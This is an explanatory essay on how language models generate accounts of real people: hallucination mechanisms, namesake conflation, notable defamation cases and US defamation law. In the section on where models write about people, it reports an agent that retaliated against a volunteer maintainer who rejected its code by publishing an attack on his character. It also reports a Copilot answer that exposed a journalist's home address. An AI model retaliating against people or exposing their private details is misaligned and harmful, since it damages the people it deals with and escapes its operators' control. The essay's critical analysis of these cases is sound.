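# How AI systems should write about real, named people, living and dead

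## What a generated account of a person is and how it can wrong someone

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce a great deal of text about real people. A user might ask who someone is, a funeral home might want an obituary, or a landlord might want to know about an applicant. An account is any text a model generates that states or implies facts about a real, identifiable person, and that person is its subject. An account can identify its subject without a name, since "the only dentist in the village" picks out one person for anyone who lives there. It can also imply something damaging without stating it. A reader who learns that a treasurer "left shortly before the auditors arrived" will infer theft.

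An account wrongs someone when it gives that person, or somebody else with a stake in the matter, fair grounds for complaint, even if it causes no measurable loss. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after its chatbot, ChatGPT, produced text for a journalist that falsely accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, notes that the journalist never republished the accusation and that Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damage. Most people would still think he had grounds to object.

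### How a model produces an account

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train one, a developer has it predict each token in an enormous body of text (web pages, books, news reports, encyclopedias) from the tokens before it, and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers turns this predictor into an assistant. The parameters do not contain a separate entry for each person that someone could open and edit, although the model can reproduce passages that appeared often in the training text almost word for word.

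When a user puts a question, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, a sampling step picks one, and the process starts again with that token added. For a question *q* and an answer of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities a language model assigns to text don't measure whether the text is true. When a person is well documented, the most likely continuation is usually also true, because thousands of texts agree on it. For an obscure person, it may only be what tends to be true of similar people, and the model can then produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact without support in its sources.

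Sampling also means that no single, fixed account exists. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes giving an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the sampler set to take the most probable token at every step. That setting should produce the same text every time, but the model produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it. Batch size affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding slightly, and that can change which token comes out as most probable when two are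 nearly tied. Both birthplaces are correct, so the variation did not wrong Feynman, but consumer chatbots generally sample more loosely, and their wording varies much more.

Many assistants now run a search before answering. The system turns the question into queries, fetches pages and copies passages from them into the model's input, which makes *q* in the formula longer. This gives the model access to recent events and gives the reader links to follow, but the answer is still new text. The search may return a page about somebody else, and even with the right page, the model may add something the page does not contain. In June 2026, a Bavarian court treated this kind of new text as legally significant. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the court found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in its search results, make "independent, new,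 and substantive statements" rather than only listing links.

Links are a weaker safeguard than they look. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 Google searches from a standard set of short factual questions. It found Google's AI Overviews correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. Google says the study has "serious holes". The questions also covered many topics, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often summaries of people's lives are wrong.

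### Where models write about people

Chat is probably the largest setting for generated accounts of people. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI's Adam Fry singled out looking up people as one of the uses. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users. An earlier study of ChatGPT messages, quoted by National Review in September 2025, counted searches about people as part of "seeking information" and judged that category a very close substitute for web search. United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the category had grown from 14% to 24% of use. None of these sources counts questions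 about named people separately. If one in a hundred weekly ChatGPT users asked one such question a week, ChatGPT would generate twelve million accounts of people a week.

A person who types a name into a search box may get a generated summary without having chosen to consult a model. Generated accounts can also reach readers through encyclopedias. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with little supervision) that wrote and edited Wikipedia entries until volunteer editors caught and banned it. It then published blog posts complaining about the ban. The entries it listed as its own covered ideas and institutions, but the same method could produce entries about people.

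Models now routinely write obituaries. FlowingData's *Artificial obituaries* quotes a Washington Post report in which an executive at Passare, which makes software for funeral homes, says that its tool has written tens of thousands of them. When a funeral home uses such a tool, a relative at least knows about the text. Cruder businesses publish generated obituaries for advertising revenue, sometimes about people who are still alive. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Obituaries Cause Distress and Misinformation* (2024), an entry in that intergovernmental body's register of AI incidents, describes a living journalist who found an obituary of herself.

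Background research is less visible. *PolitNuggets* (2026) tests how well agents find little-known facts about politicians' careers. It covers only public officials, citing the risks that the same techniques could be used to profile private individuals and that errors in the resulting biographies could harm their subjects. Models also write fiction about real people, and readers may not be able to tell which details the model made up.

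Agents also publish articles by themselves. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, turned it down because the project requires a human behind every contribution. The Decoder reported at the time that the agent then looked into his background and published an article attacking his character. A few days later, Shambaugh acknowledged in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a human might have prompted the attack. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, the operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent had run with minimal supervision.

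### Four faults

Falsehood is the most familiar fault. It can be invention, as in the answer about Walters, or conflation, which attaches one person's facts to another. Conflation is hard to catch because each fact may be true on its own. Forrester's central argument in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) is that true facts joined to the wrong name become a false answer about somebody. The website AI Standard of Care gives the example of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator and Air Force veteran who sued Microsoft after a generated summary in Bing merged him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. Conflation can happen even when the two people don't share a name. When a campaigner for disabled people died in 2023, generated obituaries also announced the death of her former husband, who was alive and read them, according to Newser's *Obituary Spam Is About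 to Get Supercharged*.

An account can also be accurate but include facts that don't belong in it. Suppose a parent asks what qualifications a piano teacher has, and the answer adds, correctly, that she once spent a month in a psychiatric clinic. Including that fact is a fault because it is irrelevant to the parent's question, though it might belong in a full biography that drew on the teacher's own memoir. Some people would deny that repeating a true and public fact can wrong anyone. They have a point when the fact bears on a decision the reader has to make, but the teacher's stay in the clinic doesn't bear on piano lessons.

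Unfair weighting is harder to see. A six-sentence account of a surgeon with thirty years of practice, whom one patient sued and a court cleared, might spend four sentences on the allegations, one on the verdict and one on everything else she did. Each sentence could be true, and a reader would still come away believing that she is dangerous and won because she had a good lawyer. A checker who takes the sentences one at a time will pass all six, because the problem is their proportion and order. Models are prone to this because a lawsuit generates a lot of searchable text and thirty years of uneventful operations generate almost none.

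Finally, an account can wrong its subject through a demeaning tone, whatever facts it contains. James Keene, whose work for the FBI became a television drama, alleges in a suit against Google that when someone asked about his net worth, an AI Overview replied that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) stresses that his claims remain unproven. If the quotation is accurate, the reply dismissed a question about money and reduced Keene to the label "criminal".

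Other accounts are polite but use the person as material. Fast Company Middle East describes a doctor, orphaned as a child in rural Virginia, whose family found an obituary of her that they had not commissioned and that a model had probably written. It was full of errors, but her daughter objected as much to how generic it was. It said little more than that she was a doctor whose young patients loved her, which would fit thousands of people. Commercial interactive replicas of the dead raise a related worry. OECD's *AI-Generated Digital Replicas of the Deceased Raise Ethical and Psychological Concerns* (2025) lists truth among the matters in dispute, along with grief and emotional dependency, since a replica keeps producing sentences that the dead person never spoke.

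Fixing one of these faults can cause another. If an editor cuts the lawsuit from the account of the surgeon because it takes up too much space, a patient who asks specifically about complaints against the surgeon gets an answer that misleads by omission.

### Whose interests are at stake

The subject has the most obvious interest, in their reputation, their privacy, and the practical things that depend on both. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent that had attacked him, mostly where people had read its article and not his reply. An employer searching his name could well read only the article and side with the agent too. Relatives have a separate interest. The doctor's daughter had just lost her mother and her father was in intensive care while the false obituary was circulating among people who knew them.

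People the subject harmed also have a claim, which can conflict with the subject's. A biography of a violent man that leaves out the violence wrongs the woman he beat, but one that names her and describes her injuries may wrong her again. Readers who are hiring, lending, or choosing a piano teacher want an answer they can act on, and an account so cautious that it leaves out a relevant fraud fails them. Historians need the record to keep facts that living relatives would prefer to lose, and they need it free of invention. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article with quotations from him that he had never written. It then withdrew the article, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports, and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. A biographer working from an archived copy would have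 no reason to doubt them.

### What scale changes

Newspapers and gossips commit these faults too, but a newspaper prints one text, on a known date, for readers who can all see it, and someone on its staff is responsible for it. A model answers each user separately. Only that user sees the answer, and the subject may never learn that it exists. In the Walters case, one person received the false statement. Google is using this privacy in its defence against the activist Robby Starbuck, who sued over false criminal records in its chatbot's answers. According to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*, Google argues that no identifiable audience relied on them. The argument has some force in a single case. Applied to a model with a billion users, though, it would give people less ground for complaint the more a falsehood was scattered across separate conversations.

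Because the wording of generated accounts changes, a complaint about one sentence does not resolve the next. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence, at one point citing a Wikipedia article that by his account contained no such claim. He alleges that versions of the claim were still appearing in late September 2026, long after he had told the company. Answers can also vary between languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report by the developers of an open model, describes tests of what happens when a user looks up a real person and might receive "partially incorrect, prejudicial information". The model mostly refused or added disclaimers, and it almost always rejected a question that presupposed a nonexistent lawsuit, except in the one less-documented language tested. A person who checks only the English answers about themselves could therefore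 miss a harmful one in another language.

At this scale, even a small error rate can harm many people. If a model gave a million accounts a day and one in a thousand contained a damaging falsehood, it would produce a thousand damaging accounts daily, with no editor reading them first. A model also tends to repeat its errors. Ten reporters who misread a court file will misread it in different ways, which a reader who compares their stories may notice, but ten users of one model may well get the same mistake. Scale can also help, because a developer who changes how a model treats old convictions or uncertain identities changes it for every subject at once, which no newspaper editor could do for the whole press.

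### The case of D.

An invented case combines these difficulties. D. was a joiner. A court fined him for theft in 1989, and he died in a road accident in 2024. His daughter is still alive. A living man with the same name has a conviction for fraud. A user asks a model with search access to write a short biography of D.

The search may well return the fraud trial before anything about the joiner, because more is written about trials than about carpentry. A careless account would then make D. a fraudster, and it might also report a living man as dead. Suppose the model keeps the two people apart. D.'s theft did happen, but one sentence about it would take up a fifth of a five-sentence life, and a phrase like "convicted thief" in the opening line would take up an even larger share of the reader's attention. If the model leaves the fine out, the person he stole from or a local historian could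 object. His daughter may read the account, or she may be the user. The user hasn't said who they are or what the short life is for.

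## How models come to say false things about named people

Suppose someone asks a model without search when D., the joiner, died. One local newspaper reported the accident, so the date may have appeared in the training text once or never. The model still has to produce a next token. It may give the right date, give a wrong one, or say it doesn't know, depending on a chain of computation that starts with the name.

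### Recognising a name

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. A name often takes up several tokens. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and those in the early layers collect the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads copy attributes associated with the name, such as a sport or a birthplace, from that token to the end of the question, where the answer begins. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this route in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

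They also looked for an internal signal of whether the model had anything to recall. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a player or a city. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

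To test whether these features influence the answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma declined almost every question. When they removed that feature's influence from the model, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

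Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and explains how it fails. In that model, a circuit (a group of interacting features) is on by default and produces the reply that the model has too little information to answer. A familiar name, such as "Michael Jordan", activates "known entity" features that switch the circuit off. The model has no information about the name "Michael Batkin", so the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has learned nothing else about the person. If that is right, a model may be more likely to invent facts about a local councillor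 whose name appears on a few dozen web pages than about someone completely unknown to it.

Later work more sharply separates a model's familiarity with a name from its knowledge of the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model, on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Given a famous athlete and an invented one, measurements of the model's internal activity before it began to answer could identify the famous one 94 to 98% of the time, even in the smallest version. The answers were far less reliable. The smallest version answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the famous athletes, and the largest for 19. More lenient marking raised those figures to 6 and 33. The small versions mostly identified the person correctly but then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer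 Robert Lewandowski never won.

Across 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. These are small models, and the prompt asked for one sentence without inviting them to decline, so that figure is weak evidence about the leading assistants. The leading assistants are more likely to share the gap between recognising a name and having the facts, since Anthropic found the same weakness in a much more careful model.

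### Why little-known people fare worst

A language model can invent dates even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The paper starts with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be used to do this roughly, by treating a statement as true if the model gives it a high probability and as false otherwise. A model that can't separate true dates from false ones in this way will also generate false ones. Apart from some correction terms, its rate of false output is at least twice its rate of misjudgements on a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors.

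Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but dates of death do not, and a million other people's dates are no help with D.'s. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let *N* be the number of training statements that give such a fact. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of people whose date appears in exactly one of those statements, divided by *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

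$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements giving the day and month of someone's death. Eighty million are about two million well-documented people, with about forty statements each. The other 20 million are about people whose date of death appears only once, in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 wrong days, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point, and the third subtracts 1.5 points. If the model is well calibrated, at least 18% of the dates of death it produces will be wrong.

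The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, roughly one in five of her next sightings will be of a species new to her. In the same way, about a fifth of further statements about deaths would concern people whose dates were missing from the training text, and a guess at one of those dates is right one time in 365. The model might memorise every date it saw once, but in practice it may fail to learn some of them, which would push the error rate above the bound.

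The remaining term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's own output that falls among the statements it rates as likely and the share of the real text that does. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model can avoid the errors if it gives up calibration, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable in a finished assistant, contrary to the common view, but that it persists because developers usually score a non-answer no better than a wrong one.

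An earlier form of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out both prompts and the option of not answering. As *Innovation* (2026) restates that version, calibration makes hallucination unavoidable only if the unseen share of facts is larger than an error term. The result therefore matters little for a topic that the training text covers almost completely. It matters most for the majority of people, about whom little has been published.

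### Filling the gap

Many facts about a person's life are easier to guess than a date. A surname is a clue to nationality, and a joiner probably served an apprenticeship, so the typical answer will often be right, though it can be wrong for a particular person.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about pairs of scientists and traced their errors to learned links between a person and an attribute, such as a prize or an institution. These links were strong enough to override a detail in the question that should have settled the answer. If models simply drifted towards famous names, they would err more often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, but they erred less often. One GPT configuration erred in 8.2% of such cases and in 13.5% of the others. Its error rate was also lower when at least one of the scientists was in the top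 1% for fame (5.1% against 10.9%).

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives an example of this kind of link. The prompt described Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist. Training text strongly associates founding several technology companies with Elon Musk, and the model's probability moved towards Musk from layer to layer. Musk's fame played a part, but only because the two men shared attributes as well as a first name.

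A model can make this kind of error even when it has learned the right fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for cases where the answer stays wrong however you change the question, usually because the model never learned the fact. It uses "semantic illusion" for cases where the same model, without further training, can answer the same question or an equivalent one correctly. A user who asks only once can't tell which has happened.

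The form of the text can also push a model to invent details. Once an obituary contains the words "She died on", almost nothing but a date can follow, even if the model doesn't know it. A wrong detail near the start can lead to more errors, because the model tends to keep the rest of the text consistent with it. If the first sentence falsely calls someone a fraudster, the second may well describe a trial that never happened.

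### Errors that recur

A Canadian case shows the harm conflation can do. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after members of the public complained, citing a Google AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender. *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026) reports that the First Nation later apologised and wrote that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you". According to Gadget Review, the Overview had confused him with a convicted man who has the same surname. MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million.

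A model can mistake two people for one because they have the same colleagues, just as it can when they have the same name. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) describes how two Claude models judged whether each of 372 pairs of entries for transport researchers referred to the same person. Both models were confident that seven pairs did, and a manual check confirmed six. The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two people with clearly different given names who had published with the same colleagues.

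In a role reversal, the model gets the person and the events right but gives the person somebody else's part in them. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had helped to expose an international bribery scandal. In 2023, people in his area began telling him about ChatGPT's account of it. Sands (2023) reports in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* that the chatbot said Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison. In fact, the Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage (Wilding, 2024). Hood threatened to sue OpenAI and then dropped the case. He told The Courier that cost was a huge factor. By then a newer version of ChatGPT no longer repeated the claim.

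Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had covered criminal trials for years. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. These were descriptions of defendants he had written about. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that the chatbot also expressed regret that someone with such a past had a family, and gave out his address and telephone number. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, which the authorities rejected because no person had written the text. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then came back. Microsoft later set Copilot to answer questions about him with a fixed reply saying he is innocent.

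Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the error to Bernklau's bylines, which put his name above hundreds of words about abuse and fraud, so that the model came to associate those words with him most often. This explanation is plausible and would also fit Hood, whose name appeared in many stories about bribes, but it is unconfirmed because Microsoft doesn't publish its training data. Copilot also searches the web, and it may have misread articles it had just fetched. Under either explanation, lawyers, judges and expert witnesses face the same risk.

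Models also invent sources, including works by real people. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, with search off, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT named the right university but the wrong year, while DeepSeek wrongly placed him at Harvard and Llama at MIT. Each title sounded like something he might have written, so a reader who couldn't find it in a library catalogue might assume the catalogue was incomplete.

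The humorist Dave Barry discovered in 2025 that Google's AI Overview had declared him dead. According to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*, when he reported the error, the system removed correct information about his career but kept the death. It then replaced his achievements with those of another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester who had died. A model can also present a dead person as alive without confusing two people. If its training text ends before someone's death, it will keep describing that person as alive unless a search corrects it.

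### What search fixes and what it adds

Search can supply facts the model never learned, as well as context that separates people with the same name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested the effect of such context on historical figures from the Mongol world, whose names appear in several languages and alphabets. Five of its test items paired two different people with identical names. Given only the names, all five models got all five items wrong. Given source passages about the period, the family and the politics, they got 24 of the 25 decisions right, and in the remaining one the model abstained. The sample is tiny, but better spelling rules could not have separated these pairs, because the names were identical.

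That test gave the models the right passages, but a live search for D. may turn up his namesake's trial. The error is then more convincing because the false statement comes with a link to a genuine court report. MacIsaac's and Barry's troubles both began in summaries built on search results. Even with the right pages, a model can confuse the reporter with the defendant, or combine a birthplace from one page with a conviction from another in a sentence that neither page supports. The pages may also omit a detail, and the model must then either leave a gap or fill it from memory.

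Wang and Song tested that choice in *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026). They took 995 of the people with the most-read biographies on English Wikipedia and wrote short texts about ordinary individuals with the same names. Some texts contradicted the famous person's biography, for example by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others mentioned only an activity such as joining a choir, and gave no occupation, age or country. The models had to fill in those details from the text alone, and could answer that the details couldn't be determined. Each text also appeared with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the celebrity's name by a single edit, and one that was invented. Since the text was otherwise identical, any difference in the answers had to come from the name.

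The study tested three commercial models on 121,594 prompts each. When the text contradicted a model's memorized answer, all three models followed the text, and in the main test none ever gave the memorized answer. The models differed in how they responded when the text didn't contain the answer.

| Model | Recognised the public figure | Claimed to know the invented name | Supplied a remembered occupation when the text gave none |
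|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 17.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna also supplied an age bracket from memory in 14.9% of the silent texts and a country in 6.8%. It never did so for the invented names. When it was told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it listed her occupation as entertainment. Of the 359 details it added this way, 354 were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have confirmed nearly all of them. But the texts were about other people with the same names, for whom the details would be wrong.

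Models filled in missing occupations more often under pressure. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate from 17.0% to 29.3%. Warning that the researchers would drop inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7%, although that sounds like a request for more care. Names also affected judgements. When a job applicant's profile listed only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating of their leadership by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, even though the model had never filled in a missing occupation.

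Wang and Song checked their invented names against well-documented people only, so a model's claim to recognise one may occasionally have referred to a real, obscure person. However, the prompt had told the models not to guess, and wrongly treating a name as familiar is the error that Anthropic described. In the same part of the study, the models were wrong about whether a recognised celebrity was alive in 3 to 5% of cases, which is a high error rate for some of the most-read-about people in the world. Part of the reason may be that a death brings readers to a Wikipedia page, so the sample probably included many people who had died after the models' training text ended.

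Two measures reduced the unsupported details to zero. The first was a warning in the prompt that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. This warning made GPT-5.6 Luna overcautious, and its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%, even though the pronouns in the text made the answer clear. The second was replacing the name with a placeholder, which raised that accuracy to 100%. Because a biography needs its subject's name, a developer could hide the name while the model extracts facts from each page and restore it before the model writes.

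Filling in a form is also a much narrower task than writing a biography. The models in this study had explicit instructions to use only the text, and a box to tick when it gave no answer. Someone who asks for a short biography of D. usually doesn't include such instructions or a way to mark missing information.

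## Defamation law when the subject is alive

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone other than its subject, that damages the subject's reputation. A radio host may have a claim if a model falsely states that he embezzled money, but a false statement that someone works in entertainment is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, only the living can bring a defamation claim, because the law does not protect the reputations of the dead.

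Each US state has its own defamation law, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists five elements for Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the plaintiff, be understood by the third party as defamatory, and cause injury. The plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person normally has to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show actual malice. Judges developed these rules for people who choose their words, but nobody at OpenAI or Google chooses the words their AI systems send to a user, and usually nobody there reads them.

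The American rulings so far come from two stages of a lawsuit. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could add up to a claim. At summary judgment, after both sides have gathered their evidence, the judge decides whether any of it would let a jury find for the plaintiff. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI at summary judgment in May 2025. Robby Starbuck and James Keene, who are both suing Google, have survived motions to dismiss. Walters also survived one, in January 2024, according to a brief filed in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), so surviving that stage is weak evidence that a plaintiff will win.

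### Would a reader take it as fact?

In these cases, whether a reader would have taken the words as a statement of fact is a harder issue than whether they were false. Falsity has rarely been disputed. Google, for example, does not contend that its statements about Starbuck were true.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he pasted in passages from the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and pasted in only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually described a lawsuit that accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation while serving as its treasurer.

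Judge Tracie Cason ruled that this text had no defamatory meaning. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Georgia law requires that people could reasonably understand a defamatory statement as describing actual facts. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the text that way. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link, and OpenAI's terms of use and a line under the text box warned of errors. Riehl had seen the chatbot produce made-up information before. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that Walters had never been its treasurer, and had a copy of the real complaint.

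Law professor Eric Goldman writes on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that if the warnings the judge relied on are enough to defeat a claim, "this litigation genre is moot". But few people who look up a stranger have the true document at hand to check against. The ruling also rested partly on the fact that Riehl himself didn't believe the statement, and states differ on whether that matters. In Delaware, Adams notes, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone believed the statement.

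Keene's case involves a more typical reader. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in return for a pardon. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from the ruling of 14 September 2026, in which Judge Thomas Durkin let most of Keene's claim against Google go forward. Google had argued that AI Overviews carry a warning and that anyone could check the linked Wikipedia page. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and seen no warning, so the judge left that dispute for later. Durkin found no legal authority for the idea that linking to a correct source cancels a false statement. He thought a citation made the statement more convincing, because readers assume that the Overview is summarising the page.

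Durkin also distinguished Walters's case because Riehl had gone to an AI program for a piece of work, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact and may have no reason to doubt the answer. The distinction makes sense for 2023, when Riehl's version of ChatGPT could not go online, but it is less clear now because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine.

Some disputed statements are close to the truth. Keene also complained of an Overview saying that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and the judge did not let that part of the claim proceed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes suits by Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the offering but left the fraud allegations for trial. Grybniak then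 settled without admitting or denying them. He alleges that Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, said a federal court had ruled that he committed fraud.

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs that blog, says the part of Grok's answer attributing the accusation to the SEC seems true and the part about the court seems wrong. Newspapers have long faced lawsuits over this kind of overstatement. A model can make the mistake even when it has the right document, because a few extra words can turn an accusation into a finding.

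### About the subject, and seen by somebody else

A statement has to refer to the plaintiff, and generated accounts usually do, because the user typed the plaintiff's name. This holds even when the model conflates two people. Bing attached sentences about a terrorist to Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator. They may all have been true of the other man, but a reader who had looked up the educator would have taken them to be about him. The same reasoning applies to the living namesake of D., the joiner. If a model added D.'s 1989 theft to an account of the namesake, it would make a false statement about a living man, even though he has a real conviction for fraud. How much the addition harmed him would be a separate question.

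The next element is publication, which requires only that one person other than the subject read the statement. This is difficult to prove with chatbots. A subject who asks a chatbot about themselves and gets a horrifying answer has not yet shown that anyone else saw it.

Starbuck lists 22 outputs from Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault, invented criminal convictions, a claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and complaints by an ex-wife who does not exist. Google argued that these answers had misled no identifiable audience. It also told the court that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce them, Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Starbuck's lawyer called that argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

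On 24 July 2026 Adams ruled that Starbuck had alleged enough. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. One asked whether women had accused him of assault, and the other believed he had joined the riot. He also said that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that the AI's own output put the number of users given false statements about him at 2,843,917.

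Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on statements from an AI he accused of habitually lying. The judge said that Delaware's test at this stage is whether an allegation is possible, and that the AI might have tracked its users and counted correctly. This is defensible as a ruling on pleadings, but the number is close to worthless as evidence unless something else confirms it, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations and may have made the figure up. Adams acknowledged that proof may be hard to find later, and Starbuck's own lawyer told the court that the two people would have to be identified and questioned. Keene is better placed because he alleges that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the Overviews.

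### Negligence and actual malice

A publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher of similar skill and experience would. Judge Cason rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a product it knew would sometimes invent things. She reasoned that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters produced no evidence of what a careful developer does or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered nobody to contradict him.

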